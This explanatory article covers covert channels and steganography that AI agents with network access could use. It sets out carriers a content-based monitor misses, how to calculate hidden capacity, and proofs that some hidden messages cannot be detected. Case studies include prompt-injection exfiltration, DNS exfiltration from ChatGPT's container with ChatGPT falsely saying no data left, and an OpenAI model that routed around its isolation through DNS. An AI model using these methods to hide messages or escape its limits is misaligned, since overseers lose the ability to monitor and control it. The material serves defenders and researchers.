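# Covert channels and steganography available to AI agents with network access

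## What covert channels and steganography are

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that acts through software tools as well as writes text. A company might let an agent post comments on a project page, commit code to a shared repository and fetch web pages, while a monitor (a person or a second program) reads everything it sends. Because the monitor judges by content, it will probably catch a password in a comment or a customer's address in a code file. But it may well miss a comment made up of harmless words if the choice between equally good words encodes a message for an outsider who knows the rule. Security researchers call this a covert channel, which is a way of passing information through something not meant for communication, or not permitted for it. Steganography is the craft of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content, called the carrier, so that nobody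 notices the message exists.

Neither idea began with AI. Much of the vocabulary goes back to two small stories, one about a bill and one about a prison.

### The bill

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program, called the service, that belongs to someone else. Even if the customer keeps the service away from all his other files, it may do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. Bad work produces wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it cannot leak the data.

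Lampson listed the routes he could think of. The service could hold the data in its own memory until its owner next called it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It could vary its load on the machine so that another program running at the same time would detect the slowdown. It could also encode the data in the bill, since it chooses the amount. The customer cannot close that route because the owner needs a copy of the bill to get paid.

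The information that a bill's amount can carry is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Two such choices distinguish four cases, three distinguish eight, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. If any bill from 100.00 to 109.99 dollars would look plausible, the service can choose among 1,000 amounts. That gives it almost 10 bits, enough to identify one entry in a list of 1,000 diagnoses. If the customer insists on whole dollars, ten amounts remain, or 3.3 bits. A channel's capacity is the most information it can reliably carry, and the 3.3 bits left after rounding are its residual capacity. Lampson thought that a suitable restriction on the form of bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate the leak entirely, he proposed letting the customer calculate the bill from the vendor's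 published specifications, with the service free to refuse the job, much as with a purchase order.

Lampson's remedies control where data can go. The strictest, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program, which he admitted was quite impractical. A looser rule allows calls as long as each program called is either trusted or also confined. These rules work without anyone reading or understanding the messages. People who run AI agents do something similar when they cut an agent off from the internet or limit it to a short list of sites. This kind of control can't prevent leaks to a destination that the agent must be able to reach. Somebody has to either dictate what the agent sends there, as Lampson's customer does with the bill, or inspect it.

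### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem in 1983, and Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* traces the open scientific study of steganography to it. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape, but the warden, Willy, reads every message between them. If he sees anything in cipher, he puts them both in solitary confinement, so they need to hide their plans in letters that look innocent to him. The usual assumption is that Willy knows the general method they might use, and that only a secret key keeps him from finding the message.

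Simmons had a real situation in mind when he described the prison. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for instance, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side therefore had to work out how the other's equipment might hide forbidden information in the permitted reports.

A passive warden reads messages and either lets them through or stops them, while an active warden changes them on their way. Anderson recounts that American postal censors in the Second World War acted as active wardens when they deleted lovers' X's, moved the hands of watches in the post, swapped loose stamps for others and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The exact word evidently mattered to the recipient, but a censor who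 only read the telegram would have had no reason to stop it. A monitor that reads an agent's comments and blocks suspicious ones is a passive warden, while a program that rewrites every comment before delivery is an active one.

### Who intends the leak, and what stays hidden

Under the standard definition, a covert channel lets two cooperating parties break a system's security policy without exceeding the access each is authorized to have (Shirey, 2007, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*). The US standards agency NIST uses the same wording in its glossary entry *covert channel*. Shirey also distinguishes storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, one party writes something, directly or indirectly, that the other later reads. For an agent, this includes wording, order and file contents. A timing channel conveys information through when events happen, as when one program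 slows the machine and another measures the delay.

Under this definition, whether a channel is covert depends on the policy. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, compares two policies. The first forbids two parties to communicate at all, and the second lets one party write to the other. Signals in the permitted direction may be covert under the first policy but ordinary under the second. An operator who has not specified which agents may send messages to which will therefore have trouble telling whether a given signal between them is covert.

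The meaning of "covert" has changed over the years. Lampson reserved it for channels such as system load and called the bill a "legitimate" channel. Crowell, Ng and colleagues describe a different distinction that Kemmerer later proposed, in which a channel is overt if it stores information in data objects such as files and buffers, and covert if it uses things like file locks and busy flags. Taken literally, this would make a message hidden in the wording of a permitted file overt, since a file is a data object. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026), which extends Lampson's problem to agents that choose strategically what to leak, treats the bill as a covert channel. This broader sense suits AI agents better, because so much of what they are free to vary is text.

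A side channel leaks information without a cooperating sender, whereas a covert channel has a sender who wants the information to arrive. NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry describes information that leaks from a cryptographic system through its timing, power consumption, or electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. The system produces these signals just by running, and only the eavesdropper wants the information they carry.

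Encryption and steganography both have a willing sender, but encryption hides what a message means, while steganography hides the fact that there is a message. Anyone who sees encrypted text can conclude that two people have a secret, and that alone may be enough to incriminate them. Anderson's example is enciphered traffic between a soldier and a hostile government. A careful sender can encrypt a message and then hide it, so that even a warden who suspects the right letter can't read it.

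The sender of a hidden message need not be the person who wrote the carrier. Anderson repeats a story that Margaret Thatcher, angry at press leaks in the 1980s, had word processors programmed to mark cabinet documents through the spacing between words, to trace disloyal ministers. If the story is true, when a minister typed a memo on one of those machines, the word processor added a hidden mark that identified him.

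### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. This is why one prompt can produce many different answers, all of them normal. It also means that a model favours a word for some hidden purpose by making that word more probable.

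Entropy measures how open such a choice is. Shirey describes it, for a message, as the smallest number of bits needed to encode all the message's possible meanings. For a single token with candidate probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Three candidates for the next token with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have an entropy of 1.5 bits. If one candidate has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, because the next token is almost certain. A 200-token comment that averages 1.5 bits per token has 300 bits of entropy, equivalent to about 37 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. On average, a sender can't hide more than that in the choice of tokens while exactly matching the statistics of the model's ordinary output, and a practical scheme may hide much less.

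### Hidden messages and hidden reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor may read these steps for early signs of trouble. A model could in principle conceal some of them, for example by writing what looks like one line of argument while encoding another in the details of the wording. Researchers sometimes call this steganography too, and the hiding can work in much the same way.

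Hidden reasoning differs from hidden messaging. In hidden reasoning, a model conceals a computation, and the sender and receiver are the same model a few hundred tokens apart. It does not need to agree on a code with anyone else, and nothing has to leave the system. A hidden message has to reach another party who can read it, so the two need a shared code, meaning a rule that connects visible choices to hidden meanings. An experiment in which a model hides its reasoning from a monitor is therefore weak evidence that the model could get a message to another agent. Likewise, an experiment in which a model sends a hidden message is weak evidence that it could hide its reasoning. A model can also do part of its reasoning in its internal numerical state and leave no trace in the text, so a monitor has no carrier to read or rewrite.

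### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent writes a note in plain English into a log file that nobody looks at, and a second agent, which it has no permission to contact, reads the note. This is a covert channel, specifically a storage channel. It is hardly steganography, because anyone who opened the file would understand the note. Lampson described much the same channel near the top of his list, where a file is left in the owner's directory. A content-based monitor would easily catch the note if it checked the log file, so the gap is in the monitor's coverage, and improving its ability to interpret text would not close it. The unsanctioned message board that supposedly isolated agents shared during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, illustrates the same coverage problem.

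A signal that no sender intended is harder to classify. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers give a "teacher" model some trait, collect its answers to unrelated requests (such as continuing a series of numbers), train a "student" model on those answers, and then question the student about the trait. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the study, the teacher was GPT-4.1, instructed to favour something such as owls or a certain tree, and its output was purely numerical. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. A student trained on numbers from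 a teacher with harmful tendencies gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues could not explain how the trait passes from teacher to student, but later work partly explains it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and that masking those tokens removes most of the effect. The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same underlying model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model, instructed to love cats, generated one million number sequences. After training on them, a student built on the same Qwen model named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80% of its answers.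 A student built on Llama, a different model family, did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one training run, although smaller tests with two runs per setting showed the same gap. A favourite animal is a very simple trait, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex ones can also transfer, including a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off), though the effect was sensitive to the details of the setup.

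By the definitions above, this is neither a covert channel nor steganography, because nobody at the sending end is trying to communicate anything. Simmons's older term "subliminal channel" is misleading here, since his prisoners communicated deliberately. This looks more like a side channel, because the information leaks as a by-product of normal operation, but there is no eavesdropper and the student simply absorbs the information.

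The classification changes as soon as somebody exploits the effect. In the Live Science article *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Oskar Hollinsworth of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, described how a person might train a hidden goal into a model, use the model to generate training data that others would find useful, and publish it. The goal could then pass to any model with the same base that somebody trained on the data. That person is a sender with a purpose, and the data are a carrier. The numbers might be identical to those from an innocent experiment, so inspecting them would not show which case it was.

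In the last case, the channel starts with the receiver. Programmers make many arbitrary choices, such as the order in which their code saves and restores values. IBM's programmers presumably meant nothing by these choices, but Anderson notes that IBM used them as "birthmarks" in court against companies that had copied its software. Similarly, one agent might happen to phrase its reports a little differently when a task is going badly, and a second agent that sees many of the reports might learn to act on the difference. So far this is a side channel, because the first agent does not intend to signal anything.

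But if the two agents train together and earn a reward for their joint result, and the tell helps the second agent do better, training may strengthen the first agent's habit. The pair can then end up with a working code that neither of them ever proposed. It is unclear when the tell becomes a covert channel, and asking what a language model "intends" may not help. A more practical test is whether the first agent's habit would fade if training continued with the second agent unable to see the wording. If it would, the wording is there because of its effect on the receiver, and "covert channel" seems the right name wherever the policy forbids the exchange. An operator who has only the finished agents and their transcripts cannot run this test, because it requires control over the training.

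## Where an agent's ordinary output and traffic can carry hidden information

The signal in that last case was a turn of phrase, but almost anything an agent is free to vary could have served as well. When two outputs are equally acceptable, a hidden rule can determine which one the agent picks without making the work worse. As with Lampson's bill, a choice among k equally likely options gives a receiver who knows the rule log₂ k bits.

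The information an agent can hide in separate choices adds up. Suppose an agent publishes a small software update. It can describe the update in eight equally good ways, list the three files it changed in any of six orders, and publish at any of four times. Together these choices allow 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 possible updates, enough to carry about 7.6 bits (3 + 2.6 + 2). None of these choices would attract attention by itself.

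A free choice is useful to a sender only if the receiver can observe it and nothing overwrites it on the way. An outsider learns nothing from the wording of a memo that never leaves the company. If a program sorts a list alphabetically before publishing it, the agent's original order is gone. But somebody who watches an agent's encrypted traffic can still see roughly how large each message is and when it left, even though they can't read it.

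### What a content-based monitor sees and misses

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists sixteen carriers in text, images, sound and traffic. (Egress is whatever leaves a system.) The table below groups most of them into broader classes and adds two others, commit messages and the choice of service. A commit message is the short description attached to a saved set of changes in a code repository. The capacities are simplified figures that assume all options are equally likely and the receiver makes no mistakes.

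| Carrier | Toy capacity | What a content-based monitor sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ten places with two equally good words each: 10 bits | An accurate, natural message | Any rule behind the choice of words |
| Order of items | Eight fields in any order: 15.3 bits | The right fields with the right values | Any meaning in their order |
| Formatting and invisible characters | Twenty places where two versions look the same: 20 bits | The text as a screen displays it | Differences in the underlying characters |
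| File contents and images | A million pixels with one free bit each: 1,000,000 bits | A picture that looks right | Differences too small for the eye |
| Commit messages | Eight equally apt descriptions: 3 bits a commit | A true description of the change | A pattern that builds up over many commits |
| Choice of service | Four interchangeable services: 2 bits a call | A permitted request to a permitted service | The sequence of services over many calls |
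| Message size | Sixteen acceptable lengths: 4 bits a message | A message of ordinary length | The exact length as a signal |
| Timing | Four possible send times: 2 bits a request | The message, often without its exact time | The intervals between messages |
| Sending or staying silent | One occasion: 1 bit | The message, or nothing | The occasions when the agent could have sent something and did not |

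Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape and letters from different alphabets that look alike. Two messages can therefore look identical on a screen but contain different characters. A program can detect the difference by comparing the character numbers, even though a person reading the screen can't see it. Metere holds that such characters have no legitimate use in an agent's text and that a filter can safely strip them from the first day. That seems too strong, because Persian spelling relies on an invisible character between certain letters, and some emoji consist of several symbols with an invisible joiner between them. The claim is probably close enough to true for an agent that writes only English business prose.

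Wording is much harder to police, because every version is proper English and there is nothing to strip. Metere tested how much hidden information wording can carry by having simple programs hide random bits in the choice between synonyms, between contracted and full forms such as "don't" and "do not", and between the active and the passive voice. Across 40 trials for each kind of choice, the receivers recovered practically all the bits when no defence was in place. Because the senders were fixed programs and the receivers already knew the code, the result measures the text's capacity and doesn't show whether a language model could use that capacity while also writing something sensible.

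An image can hide far more data than a paragraph of text. A computer stores each pixel's colour as numbers, and nobody can see a change of one step in 256. With one free bit in each of a million pixels, a single image could hold 125,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words. Much of this capacity is unreliable because many websites compress uploaded images, which alters the details that would hold the message. A series of images can also carry a more robust signal in the overall brightness of each one, which a check of individual pixels would not reveal. Audio has similar capacity. Metere argues that no program can reliably distinguish real recordings from data converted into audible tones without also flagging a good deal of legitimate audio, but he did not build a classifier to test this.

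Commit messages are a kind of wording, but they have their own row because of where they end up. A public repository keeps every commit in order, with its author and date, and anyone can copy the whole history. A receiver can therefore collect a hidden message months later without contacting the agent. Reviewers are also likely to focus on the code, where a mistake would do visible damage, and skim the commit messages.

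A message hidden in the choice of service shows up only across several calls. If an agent may use any of four weather services, each call is a permitted request to a permitted site, so a monitor that checks calls one at a time will pass them all. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the wider problem in *AgenticOS*, a proposal from Tencent for an operating system built around AI agents. An agent with permission to read internal data, summarise it with a model and write a report might leak the data through that chain of steps, even though each step obeys the rules. The researchers also list call frequency, output size, timing, and the presence or absence of an interface among the covert channels their design has to resist. They expect these channels to have low capacity, but this is a design assumption, not a measurement.

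Encryption does almost nothing to hide the size and timing of messages, so the receiver can be anyone who can see the traffic, even if the agent addressed the message to someone else. Metere classifies both as "side channels" because they lie outside the message itself, but they become covert channels when a sender varies them on purpose.

Even silence can carry information. Metere concedes that no filter can stop an agent from leaking one bit by sending or not sending a message. When the agent sends nothing, a monitor that judges messages by their content has nothing to inspect. The signal is not very reliable, because an agent may also be silent when it has crashed or has nothing to report, and the receiver cannot easily tell the difference. An operator can remove the choice of whether to send by requiring a message at fixed times, though some of those messages will be pointless.

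### Working out the capacity

The order of fields in a record, such as name, date and price, can carry hidden information if the data format attaches no meaning to that order. Eight fields can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways, which gives a capacity of log₂(8!) ≈ 15.3 bits. If everyone who uses the format puts the same two fields first, only six are left to arrange, and the capacity falls to log₂(6!) ≈ 9.5 bits.

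The longer a list is, the more hidden data its order can carry. Metere gives the same formula, log₂(N!), for the order in which an agent sends N images. The order of 20 items can carry about 61 bits, and the order of 58 could hold a 256-bit encryption key, a common size. A monitor could check all 58 entries and find them correct, because the key is hidden only in their order.

Other carriers hold only a few bits per use, but an agent can use them repeatedly. If an agent makes 20 commits a day and chooses among eight equally apt wordings for each message, it can send 3 bits per commit, or 60 bits a day. At that rate, it would finish sending a 256-bit key on the fifth day. A reviewer who reads one commit message at a time sees at most 3 bits of the key at once. The agent can also encode data in the timing of its requests. Choosing among four possible send times encodes 2 bits per request, so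 the same key takes 128 requests.

These figures are upper limits, and real channels carry less, partly because an agent's options are rarely equally likely. An agent has habits, and a sender who wants to stay inconspicuous has to keep to them. If the agent normally uses one of its eight wordings half the time and the other seven equally often, the entropy of the choice is about 2.4 bits instead of 3. If it uses the favourite for 90% of commits, the entropy falls to 0.75 bits, the daily total drops from 60 bits to 15, and sending the key takes a little over 17 days. The sender could get the full 3 bits back by using all eight wordings equally often, but a monitor with a record of the agent's earlier commits might notice the change in style.

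Errors cost more than one might expect. A colleague may tidy up a commit message before accepting it, or a busy network may delay a request, and the receiver then reads the wrong value. If each bit has an independent probability p of arriving flipped, the capacity per bit sent is

C = 1 − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. With one bit in ten wrong, H(0.1) is about 0.47 and the capacity is 0.53 bits, so the loss is nearly half and not a tenth. The reason is that the receiver does not know which bits are wrong. The sender has to add enough repetition or checking for the receiver to find and correct them, and this uses up room. The 60 bits a day shrink to about 32, and the key takes just over eight days. When half the bits are wrong the capacity is zero, since the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

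Noise, meaning random variation that the sender does not control, disrupts timing channels the most. If the four send times are one second apart and the network adds a delay of up to five seconds, the receiver will often confuse one with another. The sender can make the signal readable again by spacing the times further apart, say by a minute, but each request then takes longer and fewer fit into an hour. The lower rate may not matter to a sender that has enough time.

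The formula 1 − H(p) is less reliable for showing that a channel carries no information. A receiver who is only guessing will rarely get exactly half the bits right in a finite test, and the formula turns a chance score of 48% or 52% into a small positive capacity, about a tenth of a percent of a bit. Metere therefore estimates the mutual information between the input and output bits, which is the average amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the input, and corrects for sample size. A capacity this small hardly matters to a defender who only wants to slow a leak, but it does matter to one who claims to have closed the channel completely.

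### Leaks that leave no trace in the answer

So far the monitor has read everything the agent sends, but in practice it may read much less. Many safety evaluations look only at the final answer. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured what such an evaluation would miss. They ran an agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and put a made-up secret into the text it was working from. A simulated user then asked the agent to summarise a web page. The page contained a prompt injection, planted instructions that told the agent to send the secret to an attacker. A separate server stood in for the attacker and recorded every request it received. The researchers used those records rather than the agent's answer to decide whether a leak had occurred.

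The experiment varied where the instructions appeared in the page, how the agent reached the page, and whether the secret was to be sent whole or in pieces. That made 16 set-ups with 30 runs each. The attacker received all or part of the secret in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those cases, the agent's final answer was a normal summary with no sign that anything else had happened. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

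This barely counts as steganography, if at all. When the agent sent the secret whole, it was readable in the web request, and a monitor that inspected requests could have caught it with a simple search. Sending the secret in pieces made it harder to catch. By the researchers' measure, sensitive data appeared in the first request in 97% of the runs that aimed to send the secret whole, but in only 26% of those that aimed to split it. Splitting was also less reliable, with some data getting out in 77% of those runs compared with 99% of the others, presumably because a small model loses track of a task with several steps.

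The researchers then tested several defences on one of the set-ups, with 30 runs for each. An allowlist, which blocks requests to any site not on an approved list, stopped every leak, although the agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs. When they used a firmer system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that prohibited following instructions from web content, the secret still got out in two-thirds of the runs. Marking the page as untrusted made no difference on its own. With the firmer prompt and the marking together, the secret got out in 57% of runs.

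Filters that looked for passwords or random-looking text in requests also let nothing through, but those results are harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues say the filters block a request only after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the model tries. Yet the share of runs with an attempt fell from 100% to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such requests when a filter is active, but they describe no way for the model to know that one is, so they may have miscounted the attempts.

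Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favored the attacker. The secret was in plain view of the model, the normal system prompt contained almost nothing except the format for using tools, and they tested only one model. They expect stronger models to be at least as vulnerable, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. The opposite is equally possible if a stronger model is better at telling its user's instructions from a stranger's, and these experiments can't settle the question. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a deployed product. The finding about harmless answers should carry over better, since an agent's answer and its requests are separate outputs and the answer doesn't have to mention the requests. The allowlist result depends on the attacker's site being off the list, and Lan and colleagues note that attackers can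 sometimes work through a trusted site they have compromised.

### Routes that nobody counted as output

An operator can block web requests and still leave another way for data to get out. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes such a gap in the isolated container where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had designed the container to keep code from reaching the internet, and ordinary connection attempts failed. Other routes had their own safeguards. For example, before a custom version of ChatGPT could send data to an outside service, the user saw the destination and the data and had to approve the transfer.

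But the container could still look up domain names. Before a computer can contact a website, it must query the domain name system (DNS) for the numerical address that goes with the site's name, and outside servers forward that query. A program that is blocked from opening websites but allowed to look up their addresses can therefore still send information out. Check Point Research found that these lookups could carry data from a conversation to a server chosen by an attacker.

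A user could start the leak by pasting a single malicious prompt, perhaps one posted online as a productivity tip. An attacker could also build the instructions into a custom version of ChatGPT. Check Point demonstrated this with one that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and received what looked like an ordinary assessment. Meanwhile, the attacker's server received the patient's identity and the assessment. The attacker didn't need to copy the whole document, because the model had already picked out the valuable part. Check Point could also use the same route to run commands in the container, outside the safety checks that apply to the chat.

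The user saw no warning or request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said that it had not. According to Check Point, there was no warning because the model assumed the container could not send data out, and so did not recognise the lookups as a transfer. The same assumption would explain the false denial without any intent to deceive. Either way, the agent's own account was not reliable evidence of what it had sent. A monitor that read only the conversation would also have missed the transfer, because the data left through the lookups.

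OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. Check Point describes only its own demonstrations and reports no thefts from real users. It calls the route a side channel, but "covert channel" fits better because the attacker instructed the system to send the data.

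A similar gap turned up seven months later in OpenAI's research systems, this time without an attacker. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, an internal model was asked to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and its attempts to reach search engines directly failed. On 20 September 2026 it found that the name-lookup service passed queries to the outside, and it used that route to question a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and restricted lookups to approved names and types of query. The model was using the route to get information, not to leak a secret, but each question it asked also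 sent information out.

Two agents with no network access may still be able to communicate through shared hardware. In October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, OpenAI reported that agents on separate virtual machines (simulated computers) running on the same physical machine had exchanged test secrets this way when asked, although in most such tests the company had pointed them to the channel or given them a protocol.

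## When a hidden message cannot be told from ordinary output

A monitor can read every word an agent sends and still fail to detect whether the wording carries a hidden message. Detection depends on how the text compares with what the agent would have written without a hidden message, and cryptographers have found an exact way to make that comparison.

### Cachin's definition

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. Innocent messages follow one probability distribution, C, and messages from a sender who is hiding something follow another, S. The warden sees a message and has to decide which distribution it came from. Cachin measures how far apart the two are by their relative entropy,

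D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible message x. The ratio C(x)/S(x) is how many times likelier the message is from an innocent writer than from a hiding one. The logarithm turns the ratio into bits of evidence, and the weights C(x) average that evidence over innocent traffic. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls a scheme with zero relative entropy perfectly secure.

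The warden can make two kinds of error. He can flag an innocent message, with probability α (the false-positive rate), or pass a message that hides something, with probability β. The relative entropy limits how small both can be at once:

α log₂ (α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α) / β) ≤ D(C‖S).

The left side is the relative entropy between the warden's verdicts in the two cases. It can't exceed the right side because analysis can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. If the warden never accuses an innocent writer, α is zero and the bound becomes β ≥ 2^(−D). If D is 0.1 bits, such a warden misses at least 93% of the hidden messages. If D is zero, α must equal 1 − β, so any warden flags hidden messages exactly as often as innocent ones, whatever his method or computing power.

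### Seventy-thirty

Suppose that wherever two words fit equally well, an ordinary writer picks word A 70% of the time and word B 30% of the time, each choice independent of the last. A crude sender lets an encrypted message decide instead. Encrypted bits are evenly mixed, so this sender picks each word half the time. The relative entropy is

0.7 log₂ (0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂ (0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12 bits per choice.

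A single word choice is almost useless as evidence. A monitor that flags word B will wrongly flag the ordinary writer 30% of the time and miss the crude sender half the time. But relative entropy adds up over independent choices and reaches about 12 bits after a hundred of them. By then the ordinary writer has used word A about 70 times and the crude sender about 50 times. To use this evidence, the monitor has to keep a record of the choices. If it flags anyone who has used word A 60 times or fewer, it will wrongly flag the ordinary writer about 2% of the time and miss the crude sender about 2% of the time.

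The crude sender needs 256 choices to send a 256-bit key. When the sender is hiding a message, the average evidence against it is the same sum with the two distributions swapped. That is 0.13 bits per choice, or about 32 bits over the whole key. The crude sender is then typically several billion times more likely than an ordinary writer to produce the observed sequence.

A more careful sender chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, as an ordinary writer does. The order of the choices must also be statistically the same as an ordinary writer's, because repeating seven A's and then three B's would give the right frequencies but an obvious pattern. When both match, every sequence of choices is exactly as likely from the sender as from an ordinary writer. The ratio C(x)/S(x) is then always 1 and its logarithm always 0, so a thousand messages contain no more evidence than one.

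A sender's choices can match an ordinary writer's exactly and still carry a message. The ordinary writer's choices are random, and a well-encrypted message also looks random to anyone who can't decrypt it, so the sender can replace one with the other. This method is slower, because a 70/30 choice has an entropy of only 0.88 bits. Sending the key therefore takes at least 291 choices, 35 more than before. The 0.12 bits per choice that the careful sender gives up equals the relative entropy of the crude scheme, which measures the evidence against the crude sender. The two are equal whenever the crude sender uses all its options equally often.

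In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin proved that a scheme can be perfectly secure and still carry hidden data at a useful rate when every choice in the source is independent and has the same probabilities. The hidden share of the text does not shrink towards nothing as the text grows longer, as it did in most earlier schemes of this kind, provided that the sender and receiver share a secret key.

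### A monitor with limited computing power

Cachin's definition assumes a warden with unlimited computing time. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines security against a monitor whose computing time is limited, as it is for real monitors. In its game, the monitor may first study as much ordinary traffic as it likes. It then receives a sealed box and chooses messages to put in. The box either hides those messages in its output or ignores them and returns ordinary traffic of the same length, and the monitor must guess which. The monitor's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "hidden" when the box is hiding messages and how often it does so when the box is not.

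A scheme is secure if the advantage is negligible for every monitor with a realistic running time. Realistic means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length, and negligible means that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the key length. This standard is demanding because the monitor chooses the hidden messages itself, so even someone who knows exactly what the sender would hide cannot tell whether the output contains it.

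Hopper and colleagues proved that schemes for hiding messages in a way that cannot be told from ordinary output exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that there are any, but most of modern cryptography depends on them, so a general method of detecting hidden messages would also break that cryptography.

The theorem requires that no single outcome have a probability of one half or more within each block of traffic (a stretch of fixed length). A single choice between A and B with 70/30 odds fails this test, but a block of two independent choices passes because its most likely outcome, A twice, has a probability of 0.49. The sender also needs a sampler that can produce the next block of ordinary traffic, rewind, and produce another from the same starting point. Hopper and colleagues called this requirement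 the weakest point of their constructions. A person asked to write the next sentence of a letter twice will remember the first attempt, and a real warden could exploit the resulting difference from ordinary writing. A language model running on the sender's own machine avoids this problem because the software can return it to the same state any number of times.

### The most that a perfectly secure scheme can carry

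In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) used couplings to work out which schemes satisfy Cachin's stricter definition. A coupling specifies how often each pair of values of two random quantities occurs, without changing how often each value occurs on its own. For example, two fair dice can be rolled separately or rigged always to show the same number. Both arrangements are couplings, because each die on its own is still fair.

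A steganography scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message and the ordinary text, which is a joint distribution that links the two without changing the distribution of either. The monitor sees only the text, which has the same distribution as ordinary text, and so cannot tell that it carries a message. The receiver can use the link to infer the message from the text.

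Not every coupling is useful. Dice rolled separately say nothing about each other, and a text unrelated to the message is perfectly secure and carries nothing. The information that the text X carries about the encrypted message M is

I(M; X) = H(M) + H(X) − H(M, X),

where H(M, X) is the entropy of the pair. Perfect security fixes H(X) at the entropy of ordinary text, and H(M) is fixed too, so the only way to carry more is to make the entropy of the pair smaller. The separate dice have a joint entropy of 5.2 bits and the rigged ones 2.6. This is the second theorem: among perfectly secure schemes, the ones with the highest throughput are those that come from a minimum entropy coupling. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of it. An approximation of this kind costs some speed and no secrecy, because it is still a coupling.

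The researchers tested an approximate version on GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), a speech model and an image model, using random 80-bit messages. Its measured divergence from ordinary output was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods diverged by many orders of magnitude more. At its largest setting, it carried more hidden data than the earlier methods on all three models, but took about ten times as long as running the model itself.

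The paper's figure of 225 kilobytes hidden in 30 seconds of synthetic voicemail is too high, and was presumably meant to be kilobits. Its speech model produces 24,000 samples a second with an average entropy of 0.35 bits each. That makes about 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes, in 30 seconds, and no perfectly secure scheme can hide more than that. The corrected amount, about 28 kilobytes, is still enough for several thousand words of plain text.

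Perfect security also depends on the key. The encrypted message must be exactly random, which requires a secret key as long as the message. If the two parties instead stretch a short key using ordinary encryption, the guarantee is only computational.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

For a long time these theorems had little practical use because nobody could calculate the probability of every possible letter or email. A language model computes such probabilities for every token, which is the basis for the argument that language models make undetectable hiding practical. The argument depends on four premises: the sender knows the distribution of ordinary output, that output has enough entropy, the two parties share a secret key or have a substitute for one, and the receiver can decode exactly what the sender encoded. If all four hold, a monitor that only reads the text can do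 no better than guess whether it contains a hidden message.

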